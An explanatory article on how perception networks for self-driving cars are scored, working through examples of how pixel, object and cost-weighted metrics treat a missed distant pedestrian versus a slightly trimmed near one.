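# Pixel scores and real consequences: evaluating segmentation and detection where people can be hurt

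## From camera image to braking: what perception systems produce and how they are judged

In automated driving and mobile robotics, perception converts sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including where the road, other vehicles and people are. Neural networks do most of this conversion. Some produce a segmentation mask, which gives every pixel of a camera image a class such as road, car or person. Others draw a box around each object. Other software then uses the mask or boxes to choose a path and speed, so if a person is missing from them, the vehicle or robot may not brake for that person.

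Developers usually judge these networks by comparing the output with hand-drawn labels and counting the matching pixels or boxes. The count is easy to compute and repeatable, but it does not depend on what the vehicle would do next. Consequence-based evaluation instead scores perception errors by the harm or change of behaviour they would cause. Most published evidence on both approaches concerns road vehicles.

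### Masks and boxes

A car's camera might capture one frame of a town street with cars and vans parked along the kerb. Two adults are walking close together on the pavement, and forty metres ahead a child is stepping out between two vans.

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel only a class. The two adults overlap in the image, so they merge into one patch of "person", and the mask doesn't show how many people the patch contains. Instance segmentation outlines each countable object separately, with one mask per adult, one for the child and one for every car, but leaves out the road and the sky. Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) combined the two tasks in *Panoptic Segmentation*, giving every pixel a class and, where the class is countable, an object number. Vision researchers call countable objects "things" and shapeless regions "stuff". *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) lists cars and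 pedestrians in a street as things, and road, sky and vegetation as stuff.

Object detection gives a coarser shape. A 2D detector outputs a rectangle in the image, a class and a confidence score, but not the distance to the child. A 3D detector places a cuboid in the space around the vehicle, with a position, width, length, height and heading. This is closer to what braking requires because it includes the distance to the child.

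### From the sensor to the brakes

The chain begins with sensors that have different weaknesses. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 1,000 street scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Cameras capture colour and edges, which help to classify an object, but they measure its distance poorly. Lidar locates objects precisely, but its measurements are sparse and typically end at 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed, but its measurements are even sparser. The first lesson in the robotaxi company Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that cameras alone are not enough.

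Perception software turns these signals into masks or boxes. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a child who appears in consecutive frames counts as one moving object. A prediction step estimates where that object will go. The planner then computes a path and speed for the vehicle, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple version of the chain from camera image to braking. CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving with traffic, pedestrians and changeable weather. It remains a standard platform for developing and comparing driving software, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026). In the driving system the CARLA team built, a segmentation network sorts pixels into five classes: road, sidewalk, lane marking, dynamic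 object and miscellaneous static. The network's probabilities feed an obstacle map meant to cover pedestrians, vehicles and other hazards. The planner has five states, including road-following and hazard-stop. When the summed probability of an obstacle exceeds a preset threshold, the planner enters hazard-stop and requests an emergency brake from the controller.

Some errors in this chain have no effect on braking. Confusing a cyclist with a motorcycle could not change it, because pedestrians and vehicles share the class "dynamic object". A second sensor can detect an object that the camera network missed. A tracker can bridge a short gap in detections. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 1.2 metres between two frames of a camera that takes twelve a second, but in a three-second gap it covers 42 metres, more than the whole distance to the child. For this reason, Caesar and colleagues added two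 timing measures to their tracking benchmark, the delay before a system first detects an object and the longest gap afterwards. A camera-based tracker had the shortest gaps of the methods they compared, even though it scored 4.5% on the main tracking measure, against 17.9% for the best lidar-based tracker.

Other perception errors do affect how the car drives. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that a planner cannot reliably avoid an obstacle that perception has missed, misplaced or drawn too small unless it drives so cautiously that performance suffers. In their example, two boxes around a truck ahead are equally wrong by the usual measures, but one lies too far away and leaves the truck's near end uncovered, which makes a collision more likely. In the CARLA experiments, the modular system reached its goal on empty, straight routes in 98% of trials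 in familiar conditions and in 50% in a new town with new weather. Dosovitskiy and colleagues traced the failures to perception. When it could not find a drivable path, the planner and controller could not compensate.

### Do current driving systems still produce masks and boxes?

In the modular chain described so far, engineers build and tune each part for its own task. End-to-end systems instead learn the whole process from sensor data to a driving action or path, and a few have no separate perception output. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one that maps an image, some measurements and a command such as "turn left" directly to an action.

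Many influential designs keep the intermediate outputs. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey, go further and count extra training tasks such as detection and segmentation among the main reasons why modern systems work. The usual method is to add a perception term to the quantity that training minimises. For a planner from Uber's self-driving group, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the sum

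L = L_perception + β · L_planning,

where the first term penalises errors in perception, the second penalises errors in the planned path, and β sets their relative weight. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, list recent models that train with object detection, with map segmentation or with occupancy (a grid of which parts of space are filled), and one, DrivoR, that drops dense occupancy to save computation.

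Guan and colleagues distinguish outputs used as auxiliary supervision, which developers may discard before the vehicle drives, from auxiliary interfaces, which remain available on the road. The score of a mask used only in training is at best indirect evidence about braking. But if the running system still produces a mask or object list that omits a person, the omission can cause an error in the planner or a safety check. Waymo trains its system end to end but keeps such outputs on the road. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a sensor encoder that produces objects and semantic labels, and a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path.

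There is some evidence that the quality of these outputs still affects the plan. Liao and colleagues changed the training of SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, so that the side of an object nearest the vehicle counted for more, and the collision rate fell by nearly 30%. Chen and colleagues gave another end-to-end planner a predicted map of risk around the vehicle and reported that its collision rate fell by 35.0% and 52.9% under two scoring protocols. Their figures come from nuScenes recordings, however, so a "collision" is a planned path that runs into a recorded object.

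### Ground truth, hits and misses

To score any of these outputs, testers need a reference, called ground truth, which in practice is human labelling. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced a collection of street images from 50 cities, mostly German, including 5,000 images with fine pixel labels. Labelling and checking one of these took more than an hour and a half on average. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of pixels, and on 98% after the team excluded pixels that either annotator had marked as unclear. Even 2% of a Cityscapes image, which measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, is about 42,000 pixels, while a child forty metres away might cover 1,000.

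Annotators agree less about small objects. Kirillov and colleagues compared pairs of independent labellings of 46 street images from another dataset, Mapillary Vistas. They used a recognition score on which 100 means that both annotators marked the same objects. The largest quarter of objects scored 82.6 and the smallest quarter 51.5. Distant pedestrians appear small in images, so the reference labels are least certain for some of the people an early warning would be about. Labelling rules can also exclude objects. The nuScenes annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it.

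With a reference in hand, a tester sorts the results into three groups. A hit, or true positive, is a reported object that matches a real one. A miss, or false negative, is a real object without a match, and a false alarm, or false positive, is a report without a real object behind it. Two ratios summarise them:

- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of reports that are right;
- recall = hits / (hits + misses), the share of real objects found.

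Suppose a test set contains 100 people and a detector reports 90, of which 80 match. Precision is 80/90, or 89%, and recall is 80/100, or 80%. Both figures would be the same whether the 20 missed people were behind a fence or in the lane. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, because low-confidence detections are more often wrong. Average precision, the standard detection score, summarizes this trade-off in one number per class, and most papers quote its mean over classes, called mAP. Researchers also report mAP for end-to-end models. *OmniScene* (2025), for example, compares UniAD, at 0.380, with SparseDrive, at 0.418.

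Two detectors can have nearly the same mean average precision (mAP) across classes but differ widely on the class that matters most. Caesar and colleagues compared a lidar detector with an mAP of 30.5% and a camera detector with an mAP of 30.4%. For pedestrians alone, average precision was 59.7% for the lidar detector and 37.0% for the camera detector.

Scores also depend on how a match is defined. Kirillov and colleagues accept a predicted segment only if its intersection over union with the labelled one (the shared area divided by the combined area) is strictly greater than 0.5. A pedestrian occupies so little space on the ground plane that a small error in position leaves no overlap. When the nuScenes team applied an overlap rule to published detectors, the scores for pedestrians and bicycles were all zero, so the team could not use those classes to rank the methods. Their benchmark therefore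 matches objects by the distance between centres, with limits from 0.5 to 4 metres.

### Four levels of evaluation

Testers can look for the missing child at four points between the image and the road.

| Level | What the tester compares | What the child's absence looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Predicted and labelled class of each pixel | About 1,000 wrong pixels in two million |
| Object | Reported and labelled objects | One miss |
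| Planned behaviour | The plan made from reported objects and the plan made from the true ones | A plan that holds speed where it should brake |
| Outcome | What happens as the vehicle drives on | A collision, a late stop, or no effect if a later frame or another sensor supplies the child |

Pixel and object scores measure the perception network alone, at component level. Outcomes are measured at system level because they depend on how the whole vehicle behaves. Planned behaviour falls between these two levels, since evaluating it requires a planner but not a moving car.

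Most tests at the first three levels run in open loop, meaning the system processes recorded data it cannot influence. If the planner fails to brake, the next frame still shows the view from the recorded car, whose human driver braked. In closed loop, on a test track or in a simulator such as CARLA, the system's actions change what happens next, so a late detection can end in a collision or in a successful stop. Guan and colleagues note that open-loop tests are easy to scale and repeat but cannot measure recovery from the system's own mistakes. They add that closed-loop simulation can, but it takes more computation and the simulated world may differ from the real one. As a compromise, some benchmarks simulate the vehicle's motion through real recordings while other road users keep to their recorded paths.

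### Two ways a small change can make a person vanish

Papers on this subject often warn that a small change can make a pedestrian disappear. The phrase covers two different events.

One way to remove pedestrians from a segmentation mask is to change the input image. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, computed a faint noise pattern that does this and leaves the rest of the mask mostly unchanged. The pattern alters each pixel value by no more than a small fixed amount, and a human viewer barely notices it. It is designed to give every pedestrian pixel the class of the nearest background, such as road or pavement. Noise of this kind is called an adversarial perturbation, and someone has to compute it.

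The other is a change to the output, and it needs no attacker. Suppose the label gives the child 1,000 pixels and the network marks 505 of them as person and none outside. The intersection over union is 0.505, which is a hit at a threshold of 0.5. If the network marks ten fewer pixels, about five in every million of the image, the score falls to 0.495 and the child is counted as missed, although the mask has hardly changed.

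In the second case, the vehicle's response depends on a different threshold. The remaining 495 pixels may still raise the obstacle probability above the braking limit in a planner like CARLA's, and with another setting 505 might not have been enough. A benchmark can therefore count a child as missed when the car would have stopped, or as detected when the car would have struck the child.

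## What the formulas show: how a missing person can barely move the score

Arithmetic is enough to test the standard scores. An image of the Cityscapes size, 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, might contain two people. A near pedestrian on the pavement fills 60,000 pixels (400 high and 150 wide), and a distant one on the road fills 900 (45 by 20).

One imperfect mask misses the distant pedestrian, labeling those 900 pixels "road", but is otherwise correct. Another includes both people but makes the near one two pixels too small on every side. A car relying on the first mask could hit the missing person, while the trimmed outline in the second would hardly change how the car drives.

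### Scores that count pixels

Pixel accuracy is the simplest score:

pixel accuracy = correctly labelled pixels / all pixels.

Missing the distant pedestrian mislabels 900 of 2,097,152 pixels and lowers pixel accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. Trimming the near one mislabels 2,184 pixels and lowers it by 0.10 points, so the harmless error gets the worse score. Pixel accuracy mostly measures how well a network labels whatever fills the picture, which in a street scene is road, buildings and sky.

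One remedy is to compute accuracy for each class separately, as the share of the class's true pixels that received the right label, and then average over classes. PASCAL VOC, an early and influential recognition contest, did this in 2007. As Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, point out, that average takes no account of false positives. A network that labelled the whole image "person" would score 100% on people. In 2008 the contest changed to intersection over union (IoU), which many later datasets adopted. For one class,

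IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of pixels correctly given the class, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number of pixels of that class that received another label. The mean over classes is mIoU.

IoU corrects for the size of the class but not for the size of each person. The person IoU is 60,000 / 60,900, or 0.985, when the distant pedestrian is missing, and 58,716 / 60,900, or 0.964, when the near one is trimmed. Cityscapes averages IoU over 19 classes, so the missing person lowers mIoU by about 0.08 points.

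That is less than the variation between training runs. When Wang and colleagues trained one common network on Cityscapes several times, its mIoU was 80.91 with a spread of 0.17 points. If every image in a test set looked like this one, a network could miss every distant pedestrian and the change in mIoU would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

Medical researchers often use the Dice coefficient instead:

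Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU).

Dice rises whenever IoU rises, so the two metrics always rank two masks of the same image in the same order. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) therefore warn in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that reporting both adds no information. They also describe a pitfall similar to the pedestrian example, in which a prediction that finds only one of three structures in an image gets a higher Dice score than a prediction that finds all three.

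Boundary IoU is a newer score, and it concentrates on outlines. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary IoU*, started from a geometric observation. When an object doubles in height and width, its interior pixels quadruple but its outline pixels only double. Ordinary IoU therefore tolerates more error per centimetre of outline on a large object than on a small one. Their score keeps only the part of each mask that lies within d pixels of its own outline. If G_d is that part of the true mask and P_d that part of the predicted one,

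Boundary IoU = |G_d ∩ P_d| / |G_d ∪ P_d|.

For Cityscapes, the Boundary IoU paper suggests setting d to 0.5% of the image diagonal, or about 11 pixels. Its test of the score shrank true Cityscapes masks to 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged them again, which makes large objects blobby. Average precision for large objects was 91.4 with ordinary IoU and 55.9 with the boundary version. For small objects it was 98.4 with both, because a small object lies entirely within d pixels of its outline, so the two formulas give the same result.

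Boundary IoU is useful when an exact edge matters, but it doesn't fix the problem of the distant pedestrian. Applied to the whole "person" class, it gives 0.93 when the distant pedestrian is missing and 0.71 when the near one is trimmed, so the more serious error still scores higher, and the gap is wider. It also gives a perfect score when a solid disc is compared with a ring of thickness d that has the same outer edge, so Cheng and colleagues recommend taking the lower of boundary and ordinary IoU.

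### Scores that count people

Panoptic quality, which Kirillov and colleagues introduced together with the panoptic task, first matches predicted segments to true ones by their rule of an IoU above 0.5. For each class,

PQ = (sum of the IoUs of matched pairs) / (hits + ½ · false alarms + ½ · misses).

Panoptic quality is also the product of segmentation quality and recognition quality. Segmentation quality is the average IoU of the matched pairs, and recognition quality is hits / (hits + ½ · false alarms + ½ · misses). The score is therefore high only when objects are both found and well outlined. Each segment counts equally, whatever its area. When the distant pedestrian is missing, panoptic quality for people is 1 / 1.5, or 0.667. When the near one is trimmed instead, it is 0.982.

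False alarms that barely change IoU can also lower panoptic quality substantially. On ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, Kirillov and colleagues compared two contest entries with similar mIoU scores of 32.3 and 30.6. The entries' panoptic quality scores for background classes were 27.4 and 19.3. The weaker entry predicted small, scattered patches of classes that were not in the image, which added many false segments but affected few pixels.

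A metric can also keep counting pixels but weight them differently. Cordts and colleagues did this for Cityscapes because IoU favours objects that cover a large area. Their instance-weighted score, iIoU, multiplies each true pixel of an object by the average object size in the class divided by the size of that object, so every person contributes the same total. False positive pixels keep a weight of one, since a plain segmentation mask doesn't assign them to any person. If the two pedestrians were the whole test set, iIoU would be 0.50 with one of them missing and 0.98 with one trimmed.

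| Score | Distant pedestrian missing | Near pedestrian trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 99.96% | 99.90% |
| Person IoU | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| Person Dice | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| Person boundary IoU (11-pixel band) | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Person panoptic quality | 0.667 | 0.982 |
| Person iIoU | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Object recall | 50% | 100% |

The mask with the missing person does better on the top four scores, and the mask with the trimmed outline does better on the bottom three. The difference comes from what each formula treats as a unit. Even the bottom three depend only on areas and counts, so where the missing pedestrian stood doesn't affect them.

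Cordts and colleagues measured the same effect on real masks. They halved the resolution of the true labels, scaled them back up and scored the result as if a network had produced it. IoU was 97.2 and iIoU, the weighted score, was 92.6. At one eighth of the resolution the scores were 90.7 and 82.8, and at one sixty-fourth they were 63.8 and 35.1. Coarse masks lose small objects first, and IoU falls much more slowly than iIoU.

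### Average precision and the matching threshold

To compute average precision (AP), the tester sorts a detector's boxes from most to least confident, goes down the list, and after each box computes precision and recall. Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and

AP = the area under the precision-recall curve.

Suppose a set of images contains four pedestrians and a detector returns four boxes, which in descending order of confidence are a hit, a hit, a false alarm and a hit. After the first two boxes, recall is 50% and precision is 100%. After the last box, both are 75%. The detector misses one pedestrian, so the precision-recall curve stops at 75% recall. The area under the curve is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

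AP is high when the detector ranks real objects above false alarms. It counts people rather than pixels, so a distant pedestrian matters as much as a near one, but each person is a small share of the total. A detector that misses one person in a thousand and is otherwise perfect loses 0.1 points out of 100.

AP also covers all confidence levels, while a vehicle uses a single confidence threshold. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated car that discarded every detection with a confidence below 0.3. Detecting a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.1 can raise a detector's AP, but such a car would not brake for that person.

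Before any of this, the tester has to decide which boxes are hits, and here the matching threshold comes in. Take a box of width w that has the right size but sits s pixels too far to one side. The overlap is w − s wide and the union w + s, so

IoU = (w − s) / (w + s).

If a predicted box 12 pixels wide is shifted 4 pixels sideways from the true box, the IoU is 8/16, or 0.5. With a shift of 5 pixels, it is 7/17, or 0.41, which is below the 0.5 threshold and counts as a miss. A box 120 pixels wide with the same 5-pixel shift has an IoU of 115/125, or 0.92. Kirillov and colleagues require an IoU strictly above 0.5, so under their rule the 12-pixel box is already a miss at a shift of 4.

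At a threshold of 0.5, the largest permitted shift is a third of the box's width. At 0.7, which Schreier and colleagues used for AP, it is a little over a sixth. Cityscapes averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 so that no single threshold decides the result, but at 0.95 the 12-pixel box may be off by only 0.3 pixels.

These differences are small in the street. If the 12-pixel box surrounds a person half a metre wide, each pixel is about four centimetres. The detector that "missed" this person placed the box about 21 centimetres to one side, and a detector with a "hit" could be 17 centimetres off. A planner that keeps any sensible distance from pedestrians would respond the same way to both boxes. It would respond very differently if the detector returned no box, but that case and the 21-centimetre error each count as one miss in recall.

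The effect is stronger for smaller objects. *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (2021) gives the example of an object 6 pixels square, whose IoU drops from 0.53 to 0.06 when a diagonal shift increases from one pixel to four. The paper is mainly about training, where IoU thresholds also determine which candidate boxes count as positive examples, so a shift of about a pixel can turn a positive example into a negative one.

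Human labels are not exact enough to support such fine distinctions. Cheng and colleagues compared outlines that two annotators had drawn independently and found that the gap between them did not grow with the object's size. For a refrigerator and a wing with less than a hundredth of its area, the outlines disagreed by a similar number of pixels, but the IoU between annotators was 0.97 for the refrigerator and 0.81 for the wing. A disagreement of a few pixels can therefore push a small object below the threshold while a large one stays well above it.

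Panoptic quality has the same problem. When a matched pair's IoU falls just below the threshold, the pair becomes a miss and a false alarm, each weighted by half, so the denominator doesn't change. But the numerator loses the pair's whole IoU of about 0.5. *Maximum Matching Accuracy* (2026) criticises panoptic quality for this instability and proposes an alternative without a threshold.

Kirillov and colleagues require an IoU above 0.5 because it guarantees that each match is unique. Segments in a panoptic mask cannot overlap, so two predicted segments cannot both cover more than half of the same person. They also tried matching human annotations without any threshold and found that fewer than 16% of the matched pairs had an IoU below 0.5. This result is less reassuring for small objects than for objects in general, because the 16% covers all sizes together.

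### Two ways to average over images

A benchmark contains hundreds or thousands of images, and there are two common ways to get from these to one mIoU. The usual one pools pixels. For each class c, the tester adds up the counts over all images i and divides once:

pooled IoU of class c = Σ_i TP(i,c) / Σ_i [TP(i,c) + FP(i,c) + FN(i,c)].

The other way computes an IoU for each class in each image and then averages:

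image-averaged IoU of class c = mean over images i of TP(i,c) / [TP(i,c) + FP(i,c) + FN(i,c)].

In both cases mIoU is the mean of these values over the classes. (Wang and colleagues also describe a variant that averages over the classes within each image first, which gives more influence to classes that occur in many images.)

In a hypothetical set of ten images, one shows a near pedestrian of 60,000 pixels, and the network labels every pixel correctly. Each of the other nine shows a distant pedestrian of 900 pixels, and the network misses all nine. The pooled IoU for people is still 60,000 / 68,100, or 0.88, because the near pedestrian covers more pixels than 66 distant ones combined. The image-averaged IoU is 0.10, which is also the share of people found.

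Real datasets contain size differences of this order. Wang and colleagues show a car in Cityscapes whose side mirror covers about 2,000 pixels, while another whole car covers 1,000. In Mapillary Vistas, the front wheel of one car covers about 600,000 pixels. Reinke and colleagues note that TorchMetrics, a popular library, by default computed Dice over all pixels of a dataset together, so users could get a pooled score without asking for one.

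Image averaging doesn't help when the large and the small person are in the same picture. In the two-pedestrian example, the score for the image is still 0.985. To handle this case, Wang and colleagues compute an approximate IoU for each person, dividing the false positive pixels among people in proportion to their size. Image averaging can also miss false alarms. Their version leaves images without any real people out of the average for "person", whatever the network reports there, so a pedestrian falsely detected on an empty road lowers the pooled IoU for people but not the image-averaged IoU.

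The choice between pooled and image-averaged scores may matter less in practice than the arithmetic suggests. Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks on 12 datasets and ranked them by each score. The two rankings differed only slightly, so a developer comparing two networks would usually have reached the same conclusion with either score.

In older Cityscapes results from Cordts and colleagues (2016), a network called DPN had a higher IoU than an extended version of SegNet, 59.1 to 56.1. On iIoU, which weights people and vehicles equally whatever their size, DPN scored lower, 28.1 to 34.2. Cordts and colleagues attribute such drops to a smoothing step, used in DPN and several other methods, that tends to wipe out small objects. Rankings agree when networks make similar kinds of errors, but a design choice that sacrifices small objects can make them disagree. An attacker can do the same. In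 *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) found that the two averages diverged under adversarial perturbation.

A ranking also doesn't show how bad the worst images are. Wang and colleagues therefore propose reporting the average over only the lowest-scoring images of each class. On PASCAL Context, a dataset of general photographs, the image-averaged mIoU of the 15 networks ranged from 46% to 60%, but all 15 scored zero on the worst 1% of images for each class.

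### What the Metrics Reloaded project recommends

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough attempt to set rules for choosing scores. It comes from medicine, where a missed tumour raises much the same problem as a missed pedestrian, and it reports the recommendations of 73 experts who took part in workshops and rounds of surveys between 2020 and 2022. The group had good reason to distrust habit. When Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of 138 image-analysis competitions why they had picked their scores, the organisers cited common practice in 24% of cases.

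The procedure starts with a description of the problem, which the project calls a fingerprint. It records what the user cares about, how large and how varied the objects are, whether they can touch or overlap, how reliable the labels are, and what kind of output the algorithm gives. A decision tree then leads from this description to a set of scores. Several of its rules bear on the examples above:

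- If the structures are small relative to the pixels, consider treating the task as object detection rather than segmentation.
- If objects can touch or overlap, use instance segmentation, so that each one counts separately.
- For small objects, or objects of very different sizes, lower the IoU at which a detection counts as a match, and where sizes vary, report results by size group.
- For segmentation, compute the score for each image before averaging, and add a boundary score to the overlap score.
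- If misses and false alarms are not equally serious, use a score that can weight them differently.

For the last of these, the project suggests the F-beta score:

F_β = (1 + β²) · hits / [(1 + β²) · hits + β² · misses + false alarms].

This score equals the recognition quality in Kirillov and colleagues' formula when β = 1. Setting β = 2 makes a miss count four times as much as a false alarm, which lowers the score of the mask without the distant pedestrian from 0.67 to 0.56.

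Maier-Hein and colleagues also advise against relying on any single score and recommend reporting every score with a confidence interval. Pedestrians are often small, vary widely in size and walk in groups, so following these recommendations means using counts of people as the main result instead of mIoU, with overlap as a supplement.

The recommendations rest on expert agreement. Each part needed support from more than 75% of the group and got considerably more, but Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no method exists for measuring whether one set of scores is better than another. They developed the framework on biomedical images and expect it to carry over to other fields. The arithmetic of small objects surely does, but the fingerprint does not include how fast a camera is approaching the object.

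### The case for pixel scores

mIoU has remained in use since 2008 despite these problems, and its defenders have four good arguments for it. The examples weaken some of these arguments more than others.

The simplest argument for pixel scores is that they need only labelled images and a few minutes of computing, with no planner, simulator or test track. When Schreier and colleagues tested 3D detectors, computing the scores from recorded output took about four minutes per model, while driving one model through their simulated routes took three days on one graphics card. They also found that AP was a fairly good guide to collisions in the simulator. The examples don't weaken this argument, but it supports object scores just as well as pixel scores, because counting missed people in a labelled image also takes little computing.

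Pixel scores are also comparable across years and laboratories. The network that Wang and colleagues trained to 80.91 on Cityscapes had reached 80.97 in a separate, widely used software collection. Agreement that close lets researchers tell whether a new method is an improvement. Object scores have been less consistent. Reinke and colleagues found that two major benchmarks, COCO and Cityscapes, handle detections of equal confidence differently, so the same output can receive two different APs. In 2018 a contest on cell images introduced a "mean average precision" whose "precision" was the formula for IoU, and later papers copied it. Comparability is a real advantage of mIoU, but two networks may score within 0.2 points of each other even though one finds every distant pedestrian in the test set and the other misses them all.

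The third argument is that pixel scores are smooth. A network learns by small adjustments, so its training needs a quantity that responds to small adjustments. Hits and misses do not, since nothing changes until a box crosses the threshold. Strictly speaking, pixel accuracy and IoU don't either, because they change only when a pixel switches class. Developers usually train on a close relative, the cross-entropy loss, which Halmosi and colleagues write as an average over pixels:

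L = −(1/N) · Σ log p_i,

where N is the number of pixels and p_i is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class of pixel i. This loss is more sensitive to the missing pedestrian than pixel accuracy is. If the network gives "person" a probability of 1% on each of the 900 pixels, and gives the correct class 95% everywhere else, the pedestrian accounts for 3.7% of the loss while covering 0.04% of the image.

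That is a good reason to train on pixels, but not to judge the finished network by them. Maier-Hein and colleagues explicitly reject that step. They argue that the purpose of the system should determine the score, which can then guide the choice of loss. Smoothness also has some value in evaluation. When the 12-pixel box moves from a shift of 4 to a shift of 5, its IoU falls from 0.5 to 0.41, which describes the change far better than a switch from hit to miss.

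Pixel scores are perhaps most useful for diagnosis. Cordts and colleagues used shrunken labels to measure how much accuracy a network loses by working at low resolution. Wang and colleagues found errors in the labels by looking at images on which every network did badly. Kirillov and colleagues split panoptic quality into its factors to see where the machines of 2018 fell short on Cityscapes. Segmentation quality was 80.9 for the machines and 84.1 for human annotators, so the outlines were nearly as good. Recognition quality was 74.4 against 82.0, and most of the gap came from objects that the networks had missed, falsely detected or assigned to the wrong class. An engineer who has both the overlap and the count can tell whether to work on the outlines or on finding people, which the person IoU of 0.985 alone does not show.

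## Weighting mask errors by what is confused and where

In the two-pedestrian image, the mask without the distant pedestrian still had a person IoU of 0.985, because IoU gives every wrong pixel the same weight. A developer can instead weight each kind of confusion separately, so that labeling a person "road" counts as a worse error than labeling a truck "bus". The developer can apply these weights when converting the network's probabilities into a mask, or a tester can apply them later when scoring the finished mask.

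### From probabilities to a mask

For every pixel, a segmentation network outputs a probability for each class, for example 60% road, 30% pavement and 10% person. A decision rule then uses these probabilities to choose one class. Nearly all systems use argmax, which picks the most likely class, in this case road. In *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) treat argmax as one of a family of rules that differ in how heavily they weight each kind of mistake.

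Let p(k) be the probability that the pixel's true class is k, and C(j, k) the cost of labelling it j when the truth is k. A correct label costs nothing. Then

expected cost of label j = Σ_k C(j, k) · p(k),

and the cost-based rule picks the label with the lowest expected cost. If every mistake costs the same amount λ, the sum runs over all classes except j, whose probabilities add up to 1 − p(j):

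expected cost of label j = λ · [1 − p(j)].

This is lowest for the class j with the highest p(j), so the rule picks the most likely class. Using argmax therefore amounts to giving the same penalty for labelling a pedestrian "road" as for labelling a bus "truck".

Only the ratios between costs matter, since doubling all of them leaves the cheapest label unchanged. With just two classes, person and road, there is one ratio to set. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost c, and let p be the probability of "person". The label "road" has an expected cost of c · p, and the label "person" has an expected cost of 1 − p. "Person" is the cheaper label when

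c · p > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + c).

If both errors have equal weight, a pixel is labeled "person" when the probability that it belongs to a person exceeds 50%. At a probability of 10%, it gets that label only if c, the weight of a missed person pixel relative to a false one, exceeds 9. At 1%, c must exceed 99.

Some developers derive the weights from the data. The maximum likelihood rule weights each missed pixel by the inverse of the frequency of its true class. If a dataset contained 40 times as many road pixels as person pixels, missing a person pixel would count 40 times as much as missing a road pixel, and the threshold for choosing "person" over "road" would fall to 1/41, or 2.4%. In earlier work, Chan and colleagues had found that this rule missed far fewer objects of rare classes but falsely detected many more.

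### Three cost matrices on one network

For their 2019 experiment, Chan and colleagues ran an already trained network, DeepLabv3+, on the Cityscapes validation images and changed only the decision rule. They sorted the classes into six groups and wrote two cost matrices with values between 1 and 1,000. The "altruistic" matrix assigns the highest values to overlooking road users, especially people. The "egoistic" matrix reflects only the safety of the car's own passengers, for whom driving into a building is worse than driving into a pedestrian. A third, "robotistic" matrix weights all errors equally, which corresponds to argmax.

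These are the results for "person" in the part of the image where road is the most common class. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages.

| Cost matrix | Recall | Precision | Missed, per 1,000 person pixels | False, per 1,000 person pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.8% | 41.1% | 2 | 1,429 |
| Equal costs | 95.0% | 89.9% | 50 | 107 |
| Egoistic | 70.1% | 93.9% | 299 | 46 |

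Switching from equal costs to the altruistic matrix recovers 48 person pixels in every 1,000 and adds about 1,320 false ones, or 27 for each pixel recovered. That is a lot of false pixels, but the recovered ones may be important. Under equal costs the network mostly missed small parts of people standing behind cars or around corners, and a child stepping out between two vans looks like that at first. In the pavement region, the egoistic matrix lowered recall to 54.8%.

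Chan and colleagues chose both unequal matrices ad hoc and recommend neither. They argue that some cost matrix is always in force. The network outputs probabilities and the vehicle needs labels, so some rule must convert one into the other, and even argmax implies a cost matrix. Better networks would not remove the choice as long as some pixels remain uncertain. Different schools of ethics would make it differently. A consequentialist would compare outcomes such as those in the table. A strict reading of the German ethics commission on automated driving, which puts the protection of individuals above all utilitarian considerations, might forbid ever confusing a person with something else. In the formula, that makes c infinite and the threshold zero. Since these networks give every class at least a tiny probability, every pixel would be labelled "person" and the car could not drive, so even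 a very protective rule needs a finite c.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The cost rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. Suppose a network gives "person" a probability of 10% on a set of pixels that in fact show people 30% of the time. With c = 5 the threshold is 16.7%, so the rule labels these pixels "road", although at the true frequency of 30% it should label them "person".

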